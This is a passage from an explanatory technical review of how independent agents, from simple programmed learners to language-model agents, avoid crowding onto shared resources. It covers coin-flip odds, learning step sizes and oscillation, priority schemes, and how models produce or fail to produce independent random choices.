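This rule is also fast. In the simulations in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti, 2023), groups of up to 51,200 workers reached 80% in fewer than ten days. Biswas and colleagues then changed one detail, so that the worker who got yesterday's meal always returns. Once a restaurant has had a customer, it is never empty again, and eventually every restaurant is in use. But this takes about 2.7 × N days, or roughly 270 days for 100 workers and 4,300 for 1,600. The last few empty restaurants fill slowly because hungry workers find them only by chance.

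A middle course is for workers to return with probability 1/(crowd size)^α, where α is a small positive number. Crowds then break up more slowly, and two workers rarely leave the same restaurant on the same day. Earlier simulations cited by Biswas and colleagues suggest that the share of restaurants in use approaches 1 − α, and that the time to reach that share grows as 1/α, regardless of N. Limits on how often each agent may switch rely on the same effect. Biswas and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no rule based only on yesterday's crowd can reach full use in a time that does not grow with N.

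Workers can make use of every restaurant without choosing at random themselves. Under one rule Ghosh and colleagues describe, a worker who got a meal goes to the next better restaurant the following day, or to the worst if they were already at the best. A worker who went hungry returns to the same restaurant. Within N days, everyone is eating every day and visiting each restaurant in turn. The rule works for identical workers because the restaurants choose at random whom to serve, which gives the workers different histories. Its weakness is that a worker who has just eaten at the best restaurant has to go to the worst one next.

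### Yielding to agents with worse alternatives

The 80% rule ignores differences in what agents want. A driver with two charging stations nearby loses little by giving one up, while a driver with only one in range loses a great deal. Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Anytime Heuristic for Weighted Matching Through Altruism-Inspired Behavior*, built a rule around this difference, called ALMA. Every agent follows the same steps:

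1. It ranks the places it could use and tries to take the best one.
2. If no other agent tries at the same time, it keeps the place.
3. If there is a collision, it makes a private draw to decide whether to back off.
4. After backing off, it checks the next place on its list. It claims that place if it is free and otherwise continues down the list.

An agent's probability of backing off depends on its loss, which is the value of the contested place minus the value of the agent's next choice, with values scaled from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the probability is 1 − loss, with a floor and a ceiling (0.1 and 0.9 in some of the tests) so that no agent always or never yields.

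Suppose one agent values the contested place at 1 and its next choice at 0.9, while another values them at 1 and 0.2. The first backs off with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. In any one step, the probability that only the first agent backs off is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that only the second does is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The place nearly always goes to the agent that needs it more, even though neither agent knows anything about the other. If both back off, the place stays free for whichever agent checks it next.

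An agent using ALMA needs only a rough knowledge of its own preferences and one bit of feedback that shows whether a place is taken. Danassis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected time until all agents have settled. This limit grows with the logarithm of the number of agents and the square of the number of places. If each agent wants only a few places and each place attracts only a few agents, an agent's expected waiting time does not depend on the size of the whole system.

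In simulations of vehicles and charging stations on a city map, the total value of ALMA's allocations was 1.9% to 12% below the coordinated maximum. The shortfall was 7.3% to 43.4% with random assignment, and 8% to 24% when a central procedure went through the agents in random order and gave each its favourite remaining place. In the largest runs, with 131,072 vehicles, about 98% found a station.

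Coordination was harder when agents had nearly the same preferences, the case most prone to synchrony. ALMA came within about 11% of the maximum with few places and within 2.5% with 16,384, but the time until every agent had settled grew in proportion to the number of places. On the city map, stopping after 32 steps reduced the value by only 1.25%, but with similar preferences, the losses kept growing as the time limit shortened.

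The rule can also lead an agent to give up a place for an alternative that turns out to be taken. *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings, 2021) gives an example in which one agent values place 1 at 1, place 2 at 0.9 and place 3 at 0. It readily gives up place 1, finds place 2 taken by an agent that values only that place, and ends up with place 3. The three agents get a total value of 2 instead of the possible 2.5.

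To correct this, the 2021 version has agents play repeatedly and record what they actually lose by backing off. An agent that often finds its second choice taken becomes less willing to yield, and one that often fails to get its favourite starts with another place. In three sets of simulations, the average loss was at most 2.3%, compared with up to 16.9% for the original rule. The results were also fairer, because agents with the same preferences won the contested place on different days, much as if they had used a common signal to take turns.

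These rules assume there are enough places for everyone. In *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, Boyarski, Leshem and Krishnamurthy (2021) study many agents sharing few resources, where agents on the same resource split its time equally. Their agents do not communicate either. The agents first estimate what each resource is worth to them. They then try out allocations, with satisfied agents mostly staying put and dissatisfied ones choosing at random. Finally, each agent keeps the resource it used most. Boyarski and colleagues prove that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero over time.

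### Coin flips against small language models

All of these comparisons use simple programmed agents. Johnson (2026) compared groups of language models with coin flips at probability C/N in a March preprint, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents shared a resource with a capacity of 1 to 6. They ran on six small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

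The models did not reason about the game. In each round, a model received a string of digits showing how many agents had requested the resource in each of the last ten rounds, and it assigned probabilities to the next digit. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of all numbers that would fit within it. The result, q, was the model's forecast of the chance that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it requested the resource with probability

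d q + (1 − d)(1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 followed its forecast, and one with d = 0 did the opposite. These agents also made their final decision by random draw, but with odds that depended on a shared history.

Johnson compared five kinds of group:

| Group | How agents set their odds | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed at C/N | Calculated |
| 2 | Identical models, and dispositions that adapt to wins and losses | Calculated |
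| 3 | Different models, and every agent follows its forecast | Simulated |
| 4 | Different models, and dispositions that adapt | Simulated |
| 5 | As in group 4, but agents also join "tribes" with similar dispositions | Simulated |

Each simulated group had 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity, and Johnson discarded the first 50 rounds of each run. At capacities of 1 to 3, the coin-flippers had the least overload and the identical adaptive agents had the most. Tribes lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 2 because they tended to split the agents into two opposing blocs of three, with one left over, which kept all seven from moving together. At a capacity of 1, the groups with tribes still caused overload in 91.5% of rounds.

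The ranking changed once capacity reached about half the number of agents. From a capacity of 4 upwards, the adaptive groups of different models had the least overload, with almost none at 5 and 6, and tribes made overload slightly worse. Tribes began to increase overload at a similar point in groups of 11 and 15. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should give them all the same cheap software if it has two charging stations, but invest in diverse models that learn if it has five.

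The second half of that advice does not follow, because unused capacity matters as well as overload. Agents that each request with probability C/N make more requests as capacity grows, so they exceed the limit about as often at a capacity of 6 as at 2. Johnson reports that average demand in the groups with tribes stayed at around 3 to 4 even when there was room for more. Agents that ignored capacity and tossed fair coins would average 3.5 requests, and their overload rates would follow a similar pattern to those of the groups with tribes.

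| Capacity | Overload with odds of C/7 | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between C = 3 and C = 4, where C/7 passes one half. The coin-flippers also lost their lead there in the experiment, and the experiment's design may explain why. The adaptive groups' dispositions started out evenly spread from 0 to 1, so if the models made similar forecasts, the average chance of a request was one half whatever they forecast.

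If five charging stations turned away extra cars, they would serve about 4.5 cars a round at odds of 5/7 and about 3.4 at odds of 1/2. If overload did enough harm to justify serving fewer cars, the city could lower the odds instead of buying better models.

The comparison at low capacity is also uneven, but it favours the coin-flippers. Johnson built them with the correct ratio of capacity to agents (C/N), while the language-model agents knew neither number. The coin-flippers' lead therefore shows the value of knowing C/N as much as that of independent draws. The tribes came from an added program, and Johnson leaves open whether real agents would form them unprompted. He defends the small models as typical of software that runs on a device without a network connection. But he describes such devices as running models of 1 to 4 gigabytes, and the largest model in the experiment takes up about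 0.8 gigabytes. He also co-founded a company that advises on AI deployment, though he states that the work was neither developed for it nor funded by it.

### Larger models that knew the capacity

Two of these objections don't apply to Mori and Johnson's February 2026 study. Its larger models included GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its prompts stated the number of agents and the capacity. Groups of four agents with capacity for two still exceeded that capacity far more often than they would have by flipping coins.

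The scoring explains part of that gap. An agent that requests a unit wins if at most one of the other three does the same, and an agent that holds back wins only if all three others request. If independent agents all request with the same probability p, these chances are equal at p ≈ 0.65, and no agent can gain by changing its own odds. The supply is then overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, close to what independent agents seeking their own points would produce, and only the larger models, at 72.5%, were clearly worse. Coin flips at C/N do better than either group because those odds are set to match demand to capacity, not to maximise each agent's points.

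Prompts had a large effect on demand. In groups of three with room for one, agents told to be cautious overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds, about the same as the 25.9% expected from agents choosing at random with p = 1/3. Agents told to expect past patterns to continue overloaded it in 81% of rounds, and agents told to do the opposite of others in 70%. A cautious prompt works like a lower p, but nobody can calculate in advance how much lower.

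Fixed odds also share the resource more evenly. Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents in their study into three types by behaviour, and none requested at a steady rate near C/N. Almost half the agents requested in about 85% of rounds. A quarter requested in only about 20%, and their longest spell without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds, in runs of at most 100 rounds. If three agents chose at random with fixed odds and one unit was available, an agent's longest spell without it in 100 rounds would typically be about 20.

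## How to tune exploration and step size so that learners do not swing together

Fixed odds work only if someone knows how many agents share the resource and how much it can serve, and corrects the odds when either number changes. Learning agents can find suitable odds from feedback instead. But similar learners receive similar feedback, which can lead them to shift their odds in the same direction at the same time. Private random draws do not prevent this, because the odds move together.

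### From payoffs to odds

Many learning rules turn payoffs into probabilities with the logit rule. An agent that expects payoff U_a from option a chooses it with probability

exp(U_a/τ) ÷ [sum of exp(U_b/τ) over all options b]

The temperature τ sets the amount of exploration and has the same units as the payoffs. If one of two roads is ten minutes faster, a driver picks it 99% of the time at τ = 2 minutes, 73% at τ = 10 and 52% at τ = 100.

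In the commuting experiment, a trip on either of two identical roads takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road. If 60% of a large crowd takes road A one day, A takes 68 minutes and B takes 52. If every driver then applies the logit rule to those times with τ = 10, only 17% choose A the next day. B then takes 87 minutes and A takes 33, so 99.5% choose A the day after. Any one driver's reaction to the 16-minute difference is reasonable, but only one in six of the drivers on A needed to switch to equalise the times.

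A higher temperature τ weakens drivers' reaction to differences in travel time. If one road's share of drivers exceeds one half by a small amount d, that road is 160d minutes slower. Near an even split, the logit rule turns a difference of D minutes into a shift of D/(4τ) in the share, so the next day the other road has an excess of 40d/τ. The swings shrink only if τ is above 40 minutes. At that temperature, a driver picks a road that is ten minutes faster only 56% of the time.

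### Small and large steps

Drivers can also avoid overshooting by adjusting their odds a little each round instead of recomputing them from yesterday's times alone. In multiplicative-weights learning, each driver keeps a weight for every road and chooses each road with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the driver multiplies each road's weight by (1 − ε)^minutes, where ε is the learning rate and minutes is the road's travel time that round. This factor equals exp(−η × minutes), with η = ln[1/(1 − ε)]. The step size η is roughly the fraction by which one extra minute cuts a road's weight. This is the logit rule applied to each road's total travel time so far, with temperature 1/η.

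If all drivers start with the same weights and x is the share on road A, the odds x/(1 − x) change as follows:

New odds = old odds × exp[−160η(x − 1/2)]

With 60% of drivers on A, the odds are 1.5. A step size of 0.1 multiplies them by exp(−1.6), or about 0.20, which lowers the odds to 0.30 and A's share to 23%. The table continues the calculation for three step sizes.

| Round | Share on A, η = 0.0125 | Share on A, η = 0.04 | Share on A, η = 0.1 |
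|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 44.2% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 53.5% | 95.6% |
| 4 | 51.3% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 51.2% | 97.2% |
| 6 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 1.8% |

When the split is nearly even, each day's update multiplies the excess on road A by 1 − 40η, so the excess shrinks only if η is below 0.05. For the smallest step the factor is 0.5, and the excess halves each day. For the middle step it is −0.6, so the excess switches roads each day but shrinks by 40%. For the largest step it is −3, and the swings grow until about 98% of drivers take one road one day and the other road the next. The average trip then takes 97 minutes instead of 60, even though every driver chooses at random. The correlation between two drivers' choices is about 0.92, entirely because their odds of choosing each road move together.

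### When the learners cycle and when they turn chaotic

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved what happens on either side of that line. Their model has a continuum of drivers, each a negligible part of the traffic, who all use the same step size and learn the cost of both roads after every round. Cost rises linearly with traffic. Two numbers determine the behaviour. The balanced share, b, is the fraction of drivers on road A at which both roads cost the same. The other number, a, is the step size times the change in the cost difference if all drivers moved from one road to the other. In the example above, b = 1/2 and a = 160η.

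When the roads are equal and a is at most 8, the crowd settles at an even split from any starting point with some drivers on both roads (a = 8 corresponds to η = 0.05 here). When a is above 8, the crowd ends up alternating between two splits from all but a countable set of starting points. As a grows, the alternation approaches the worst case, where everyone takes one road and then everyone takes the other. If travel time is proportional to traffic, with no fixed part like the 20 minutes above, the worst case doubles the average travel time compared with an even split.

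For unequal roads, the balanced share becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/[b(1 − b)], which is about 9.5 if b = 0.7. If a is large enough, there are cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. Most starting points may still lead to a regular cycle, so a typical crowd need not behave chaotically.

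The largest safe step size depends on the number of drivers. On a real road, delay depends on how many cars there are rather than their share of the total. Doubling the number of drivers doubles the time difference that a 60–40 split causes, so it halves the largest safe step size. A company that tests a learning rule on a hundred agents may therefore find that a thousand agents using the same rule start to swing together. Steps that shrink over time eventually become small enough for a fixed population, but Chotibut and colleagues show that a large crowd can first spend a very long time swinging. If the population grows as the steps shrink, it may never settle.

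Average traffic gives no warning. In every case, chaotic or not, the long-run average share on road A is exactly b. The harm appears in the variance, since Chotibut and colleagues show that when cost is proportional to traffic

Average cost ÷ lowest possible cost = 1 + [variance of the share ÷ b(1 − b)]

The price of anarchy, a standard measure of efficiency, also does not reveal the problem. It is the ratio of total travel time at the worst equilibrium, where no driver gains by switching alone, to the lowest possible total. In these games the ratio is 1, meaning that the equilibrium is efficient, but above the threshold the learners never reach equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to more than two roads, learners with different step sizes and large finite groups.

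Even two agents can swing together. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two agents choosing between two links, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When both agents start with the same odds and use a learning rate of ε = 1 − e^(−10), almost every start leads to a two-round cycle in which each agent's chance of using the first link alternates between about 14% and 86%. With one link 40% more costly and ε = 1 − e^(−40), the game has chaotic paths. These rates are extreme because two agents add little to each other's costs. In the notation above, they correspond to a = 10 and a = 24.

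A small change to the formula removes the cycles. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that agents converge in every congestion game if they multiply each weight by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost. This holds for any number of agents, even if their learning rates differ, as long as ε is small enough to keep the multiplier positive. The proof shows that every round lowers the expected value of a single quantity, the game's potential, until the agents reach a resting point.

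That condition requires ε to be below 0.01 per minute, because a trip on the two roads can take up to 100 minutes. At an even split, when each trip takes 60 minutes, the largest permitted ε works like a step size of 0.01/(1 − 0.6) = 0.025 in the original rule, half the value at which swings begin. Agents using the linear formula must therefore take small steps, and even smaller ones as more traffic raises the highest possible cost. They also need to know the expected cost of each option, including those they did not choose.

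### How much exploration gives a single resting point

Q-learning, a common method of learning by trial and error, combines the two settings. An agent keeps a score for each option. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, by Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, analyses a version in which the new score is (1 − α) times the old score plus the latest payoff, and the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × score). α is the rate at which old payoffs fade, and β is the step size. If α is 0, the rule becomes multiplicative weights.

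Scores stop changing when they equal payoff/α. The choice probabilities are then proportional to exp(payoff/τ), with τ = α/β, which is the logit rule again. At this resting point, called a quantal response equilibrium, each agent's choice probabilities are the logit response to everyone else's. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras that, in any finite game, smooth Q-learning with a high enough τ converges to a single resting point from any start that gives every option a nonzero probability.

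"Smooth" means that α and β both shrink towards zero while their ratio stays fixed, so agents adjust continuously and cannot overshoot between rounds. Real agents update in steps, so temperature alone does not determine whether they settle. In the two-road game, each round multiplies a small excess by 1 − α − 40β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the temperature is 10, the multiplier is −4, and the crowd swings, as in the first example. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the temperature is still 10, but the multiplier is 0.5 and the crowd settles. Smaller steps and longer memory also make agents respond more slowly when conditions change.

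How much exploration is enough depends on how many players there are and how their payoffs are related. Chan and colleagues studied games with payoffs drawn at random, where a parameter sets the correlation c between players' payoffs. For many players p and many actions, their calculations suggest a critical temperature of about

(1 + c) √[e(p − 1)]

in units adjusted for the number of actions. Players with identical payoffs (c = 1) need about twice as much exploration as players in a zero-sum game, where c is close to 0 if there are many players. Below the critical level, players with aligned payoffs may end up at different resting points depending on where they start, while players with opposed payoffs may behave chaotically.

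To check this, Chan and colleagues simulated 40 random games at each setting, with two, three or five players and 100 starting points per game. The simulations broadly matched the fuller version of the formula, although players often needed less exploration than it predicted when their payoffs were nearly unrelated. These are typical results for random games, but a congestion game has a particular structure, so its threshold has to be worked out separately.

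A single resting point can still be poor. The logit rule maximises expected payoff plus τ times a measure of randomness that never exceeds ln n for n options. An agent at the resting point therefore gets at most τ ln n less than it would from its best option. The loss can be large if there are many bad options. Suppose drivers can also choose among twenty detours that always take 120 minutes. At τ = 40, about 56% of them take detours, and the average trip takes 84 minutes. At τ = 10, only 2% do, and the average trip takes 60.5 minutes, close to the optimum of 60. Reducing the step size therefore prevents swings with less loss of payoff than raising the temperature. Chan and colleagues suggest the critical temperature as a reasonable choice because it stops agents from settling at a bad resting point because of where they started, but they do not establish which temperature gives the best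 result.

### Letting one agent move at a time

Overshooting happens only when several agents react to the same imbalance. If 30 of 50 drivers are on road A and only one may reconsider at a time, each sees the effect of earlier moves. After five have moved, the split is even and nobody gains by switching. In a congestion game, agents that move one at a time, and only to better options, always settle eventually.

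Log-linear learning adds exploration to this procedure. At each step, one randomly chosen agent applies the logit rule to its payoffs, given the others' current actions, which they repeat. If each agent's payoff is its own contribution to the group's total W, the long-run probability of any arrangement is proportional to exp(W/τ). When the temperature τ is low, the group therefore spends nearly all its time in the best arrangements, although it may take a very long time to find them. Someone also has to choose who moves next, and in a group of a thousand, each agent moves only once every thousand steps on average.

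Random priorities solve both problems in some settings. *Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games* (Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) proposes a method in which every agent picks its intended next action in each round. Agents that want to change draw a random number between 0 and 1, except for a few that stay put by chance. Each compares its number with those of the agents whose payoffs or available actions it might affect, and moves only if its own is the highest. Agents far enough apart can move in the same round. Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu prove that the method does not change which arrangements remain likely in the long run as exploration shrinks towards zero.

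The test used five mobile agents that tried to cover the most valuable parts of a grid with 80 positions. The best possible coverage was worth 106. Over 50 runs, average coverage with random priorities reached 90 after 73 rounds and 100 after 134. With single moves, it took 280 rounds to reach 90 and 644 to reach 100. Most of the gain came after the agents had spread out and could move without affecting each other.

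A single crowded resource offers no such gain. Every driver on the two roads affects every other, so only the driver with the highest number moves each round. The agents must also exchange their numbers each round. They could avoid this by deciding independently when to update, but Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu note that they may then have to learn even more slowly to remain stable.

### A temperature for agents that may lose contact

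Log-linear learning assumes that the agent whose turn it is can see what the others are doing. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies the case where this information is lost and nobody can change the temperature in time. In the model, each agent picks one resource to cover, and the group earns the value of each covered resource once, however many agents cover it. Agents that can see each other avoid covered resources, but "blind" agents value each resource as if they were alone, so at low temperatures they all crowd onto the most valuable one they can reach.

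In the first of two theorems, Hill and colleagues prove that for any game and any small loss the operator will accept, there is a positive temperature at which agents that can see each other stay within that loss of the optimum, while blind agents still achieve more than zero. Sighted agents approach the optimum as the temperature falls, and blind agents sometimes hit on a good arrangement at any positive temperature. The guarantee for blind agents is weak, because what they achieve may be only slightly above zero.

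The second theorem shows that no method of choosing the temperature from the details of the game can guarantee blind agents any positive level of performance in every game. The proof uses games with a growing number of nearly worthless resources. If the temperature stays high, blind agents spend almost all their time on these resources, but lowering it enough to prevent that makes them crowd onto the most valuable resource again.

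The numerical example has 100 agents. One always covers a central resource worth 1. Each of the others can choose that resource, one of its own worth 0.75, one worth 0.25, or any of 25 worth 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.107, agents that can see each other lose 3% of the optimum. Hill and colleagues report that blind agents, which cannot see each other, gain 10% from their worst result at the same temperature. Their formulas show that this is a rise from about 1.3% of the optimum, when only the central resource is covered, to 10%. This is a large relative improvement, but blind agents still lose 90% of the possible value.

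More exploration would help the blind agents but make agents that can see each other do much worse. At a temperature of 0.3, the same formulas give the blind agents about 21% of the optimum, while agents that can see each other fall to 33%. An agent that can tell when it has lost contact could avoid this trade-off by keeping a low temperature in normal conditions and switching to another rule when it is blind.

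### Copies of one trained policy

Many deployed agents no longer learn. Each runs a copy of a policy that a developer trained beforehand. The policy is a fixed rule for choosing actions from observations. These agents have no step size to adjust, and if the policy is deterministic, copies that receive the same observations take the same actions, as Angluin's result implies.

An early example is the surveillance simulation in *Single-Agent Policies for the Multi-Agent Persistent Surveillance Problem via Artificial Heterogeneity* (Kent, Richards and Johnson, 2020). Agents patrolled a square divided into 56 hexagonal cells. A cell's score rose while an agent was in it and decayed after the agent left, so the group did best by spreading out. Each agent saw only the scores of its own cell and the neighbouring cells. Kent and colleagues designed or trained the policies for one agent, then ran one,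 three or ten copies in the same area.

Whenever two copies of an agent entered the same cell, they saw the same scores, chose the same direction and moved on together. Copies got stuck together in this way under three policies that worked well for a single agent: a rule of moving to the lowest-scoring neighbour and two trained neural networks. With ten copies, these policies did worse on average than wandering at random.

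Slight noise removed the long-term drop in performance in both of Kent and colleagues' tests. In the first, they added a private random number of at most 0.1 to each of the two numbers, between −1 and 1, that encoded an agent's direction. In the second, they instead added at most 1 to the cell scores the agent saw, which ran from 0 to 20. Small noise was enough because the agents only had to separate once, after which they were in different cells and saw different scores. A fifth policy, which followed a fixed route, gained little from noise because its agents bunched up behind each other along the route.

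Agents that have to take particular roles need more than noise. Patil and colleagues solved the game of choosing different actions with Diamond Attention, a method that ranks the agents afresh at every step by the random numbers they share. When choosing an action, each agent takes account only of the agents with higher numbers. The agent with the highest number therefore considers only the task, and the others can fit their choices around those of the agents above them. With three players and three actions, the method succeeded every time after direct training, compared with 22% of the time for players choosing at random.

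Patil and colleagues also tested it on movement tasks and simulated combat. A single policy trained with four agents worked for teams of two to eight that had to spread out over landmarks or collect food. When four agents collected food, a version without the random ordering did about as well, probably because the food kept reappearing in random places and gave each agent a different view.

In the combat game, a simplified form of StarCraft, the agents trained on one battle and then fought a larger one without further training.

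| Version | Wins in the training battle | Wins in the larger battle |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 83.2% | 49.7% |
| No ordering | 100% | 0% |
| Unstructured noise in the network | 100% | 0% |

The ordering lowered performance in the familiar battle but was the only version that won any of the larger ones. Patil and colleagues conclude that the agents needed the structure of the ordering and not just randomness. This result comes from one pair of battles. The method also requires agents to broadcast within a single step. In the game that rewards players when they all choose different actions, training failed at around five players, because players choosing at random almost never all pick different actions and so rarely receive a reward to learn from.

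### When the experiments themselves coincide

Exploring at the same moments can also mislead learners. Suppose two shops each try a high and a low price equally often and learn only from their own profits. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 12 and the other earns 3. When the shops experiment independently, the high price earns 6.5 on average and the low price earns 9, so both learn to charge less. If their prices always match, the high price earns 10 and the low price earns 6, so both learn to charge more. The high price earns more on average once their prices match in more than about 69% of rounds, a correlation of 0.38.

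*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) shows this effect in simulations. The sellers used a standard learning algorithm that ignored competitors and contained no random draws. Prices ended up near the competitive level when sales were noisy, but when sales gave a clear signal, the sellers' experiments became correlated and prices rose, sometimes to the monopoly level. The noise in sales worked like a private draw because it gave the two algorithms different histories.

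In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza mathematically analysed a related mechanism they call spontaneous coupling, in which the algorithms' estimates become linked and lead them back to profitable high prices from time to time. The link disappears if each algorithm also learns what the prices it did not charge would have earned. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* by Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) found that the outcome depends strongly on the choice of algorithm and that sellers using the same algorithm can be more prone to high prices. Customers are therefore better protected when sellers explore by separate random draws than when they all follow the same deterministic schedule of experiments.

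## How to give language-model agents independent randomness

A programmed agent can get a private draw by calling a random-number generator. A language model seems to have randomness built in. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two calls with the same prompt use separate picks, so their answers can differ.

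In practice the answers often match, because identical prompts lead to identical probabilities, and for a choice between a few options these are often close to 0 or 1. Suppose nine agents receive the same prompt, and each has a 99.9% chance of choosing server A. Even though they choose independently, all nine choose A in 99.1% of rounds.

Raising the temperature may do little to vary the agents' choices when the model strongly favours one option. If the answer is a single token, the software applies the logit rule to the model's scores, so doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 999 to 1 in favour of A become about 32 to 1, and each agent still picks A about 97% of the time. A temperature high enough to split the agents could also make the rest of the model's output less reliable, and the designer would have to find a new value for every prompt.

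Shared prompts also act as a common signal. If the probability of choosing A varies between prompts, the agents' choices are correlated over many rounds.

### Asking a model for a random answer

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a direct test in which a model was asked for a uniformly random value in several formats, with 200 calls for each.

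| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

If ten agents used this model's random numbers to choose among ten servers, nearly all of them would go to server 7. Forbidding the favourite number doesn't solve the problem. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also had favourites between 1 and 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). The bias is already in the probabilities from which the software picks a token. Procedures that begin with the model making up a random number have the same weakness.

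*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that bias in random choices varies with the model, the language of the prompt and the number of options. Several models gave nearly fair coin tosses in one language but strongly favoured one side in another. Most models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives when asked for a whole number between −10 and 10, but most came close to uniform when asked to make up a four-digit PIN.

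That last result suggests asking the model for a long random string and converting it into a choice. Ezaki and colleagues cite earlier work in which models matched target probabilities better when they did this. A designer would still have to test the method on each model. Also, a program that can convert the string can just as easily draw the random number itself.

### When agents use an identifier as their dice

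Models that reason before answering can also base a choice on something in the prompt that looks random. Ezaki and colleagues examined this in an October 2026 paper on groups of four agents, in which each agent decided whether to participate in a task without seeing the others' choices. The group's goal, given in the prompt, was to keep the share of participants f close to one third by minimising the loss (f − 1/3)². The prompt did not include an instruction to choose randomly or the number of agents.

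The prompts also contained an identifier, a 32-character string that represents a very large number. Software routinely attaches such identifiers to agents, messages and records. The identifier was unrelated to the task, and the prompts included no instructions for using it.

Ezaki and colleagues first tested single agents on 64 identifiers. In all seven settings with reasoning switched on, the choice depended on the identifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini Flash models mostly followed a threshold rule, dividing the range of possible identifiers at the target fraction and participating if theirs was in the lower part. GPT-5.4 mini participated more often when the identifier was divisible by 3. With reasoning switched off, none of the three models tested followed either rule. These rules describe the pattern of answers, but the models may have computed their answers in some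 other way.

A threshold rule works well if each agent has its own random identifier, which serves as a private random draw. If all four agents share the same identifier, they all make the same choice.

Three reference values help in judging the results. If four agents participate independently with probability 1/3, the expected loss is the variance of f, which is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or 0.056. If all four always match but participate at the same average rate, the variance is four times as large, and the loss is 0.222. If nobody ever participates, the loss is 0.111. A group that always acts together therefore has twice the loss of one that never participates, even though its average rate is correct.

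Each result in the table comes from 64 groups.

| Information added to the prompt | GPT-6 Sol: participation | Unanimous groups | Loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash: participation | Unanimous groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 39% | 0.067 | 0% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Own random identifier | 36% | 13% | 0.041 | 30% | 20% | 0.047 |
| Own random number | 33% | 20% | 0.051 | 33% | 20% | 0.051 |
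| Own counter, from 1 to 4 | 57% | 0% | 0.075 | 22% | 31% | 0.043 |
| Same random identifier for all | 36% | 91% | 0.211 | 32% | 88% | 0.192 |
| Own identifier that starts with the time | 95% | 78% | 0.385 | 93% | 73% | 0.368 |

With a shared identifier, participation stayed close to one third, so checking average rates would not have revealed a problem. But 91% and 88% of the groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent agents with the same rates. Most of the loss came from covariance between the agents' choices.

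Identifiers that start with the time caused a different failure. Many databases and programming languages now generate these by default or as an option, because they sort by date. Every agent had a different identifier, but they were poor random numbers because all were created in the same millisecond and so had the same leading digits. Divided by the largest possible identifier, each was about 1/157, far below the threshold of 1/3, so nearly every agent participated. More than 95% of the resulting loss came from the wrong average rate and almost none from covariance.

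Ezaki and colleagues confirmed the role of the timestamp by changing the date. At a target of 1/145, the threshold rule says an agent should participate if its identifier was created in 2016 or 2026, but not if it was created in 2036, because the leading digits are then larger. With plain 32-character identifiers, GPT-6 Sol followed the rule for every combination of three dates and four targets. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed it less closely. Adding hyphens to the identifiers reduced GPT-6 Sol's participation from 95% to 38% in cases where the rule called for it.

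Simple counters prevented unanimous groups with GPT-6 Sol but not with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even with GPT-6 Sol, agents numbered 1 to 4 participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups, a pattern nobody could have planned. Ezaki and colleagues' predictions from the single-agent tests had worked well for identifiers but failed for counters.

Private random numbers were the most dependable input. In all 768 decisions, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna participated if and only if the number was below 1/3. Their losses were 0.051, slightly below the independent reference of 0.056 because of the particular numbers drawn.

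### Telling agents to choose independently

Telling agents to randomise can fail. Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction that each agent participate with probability 1/3, at random and independently of the others. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol participated in 3% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in none.

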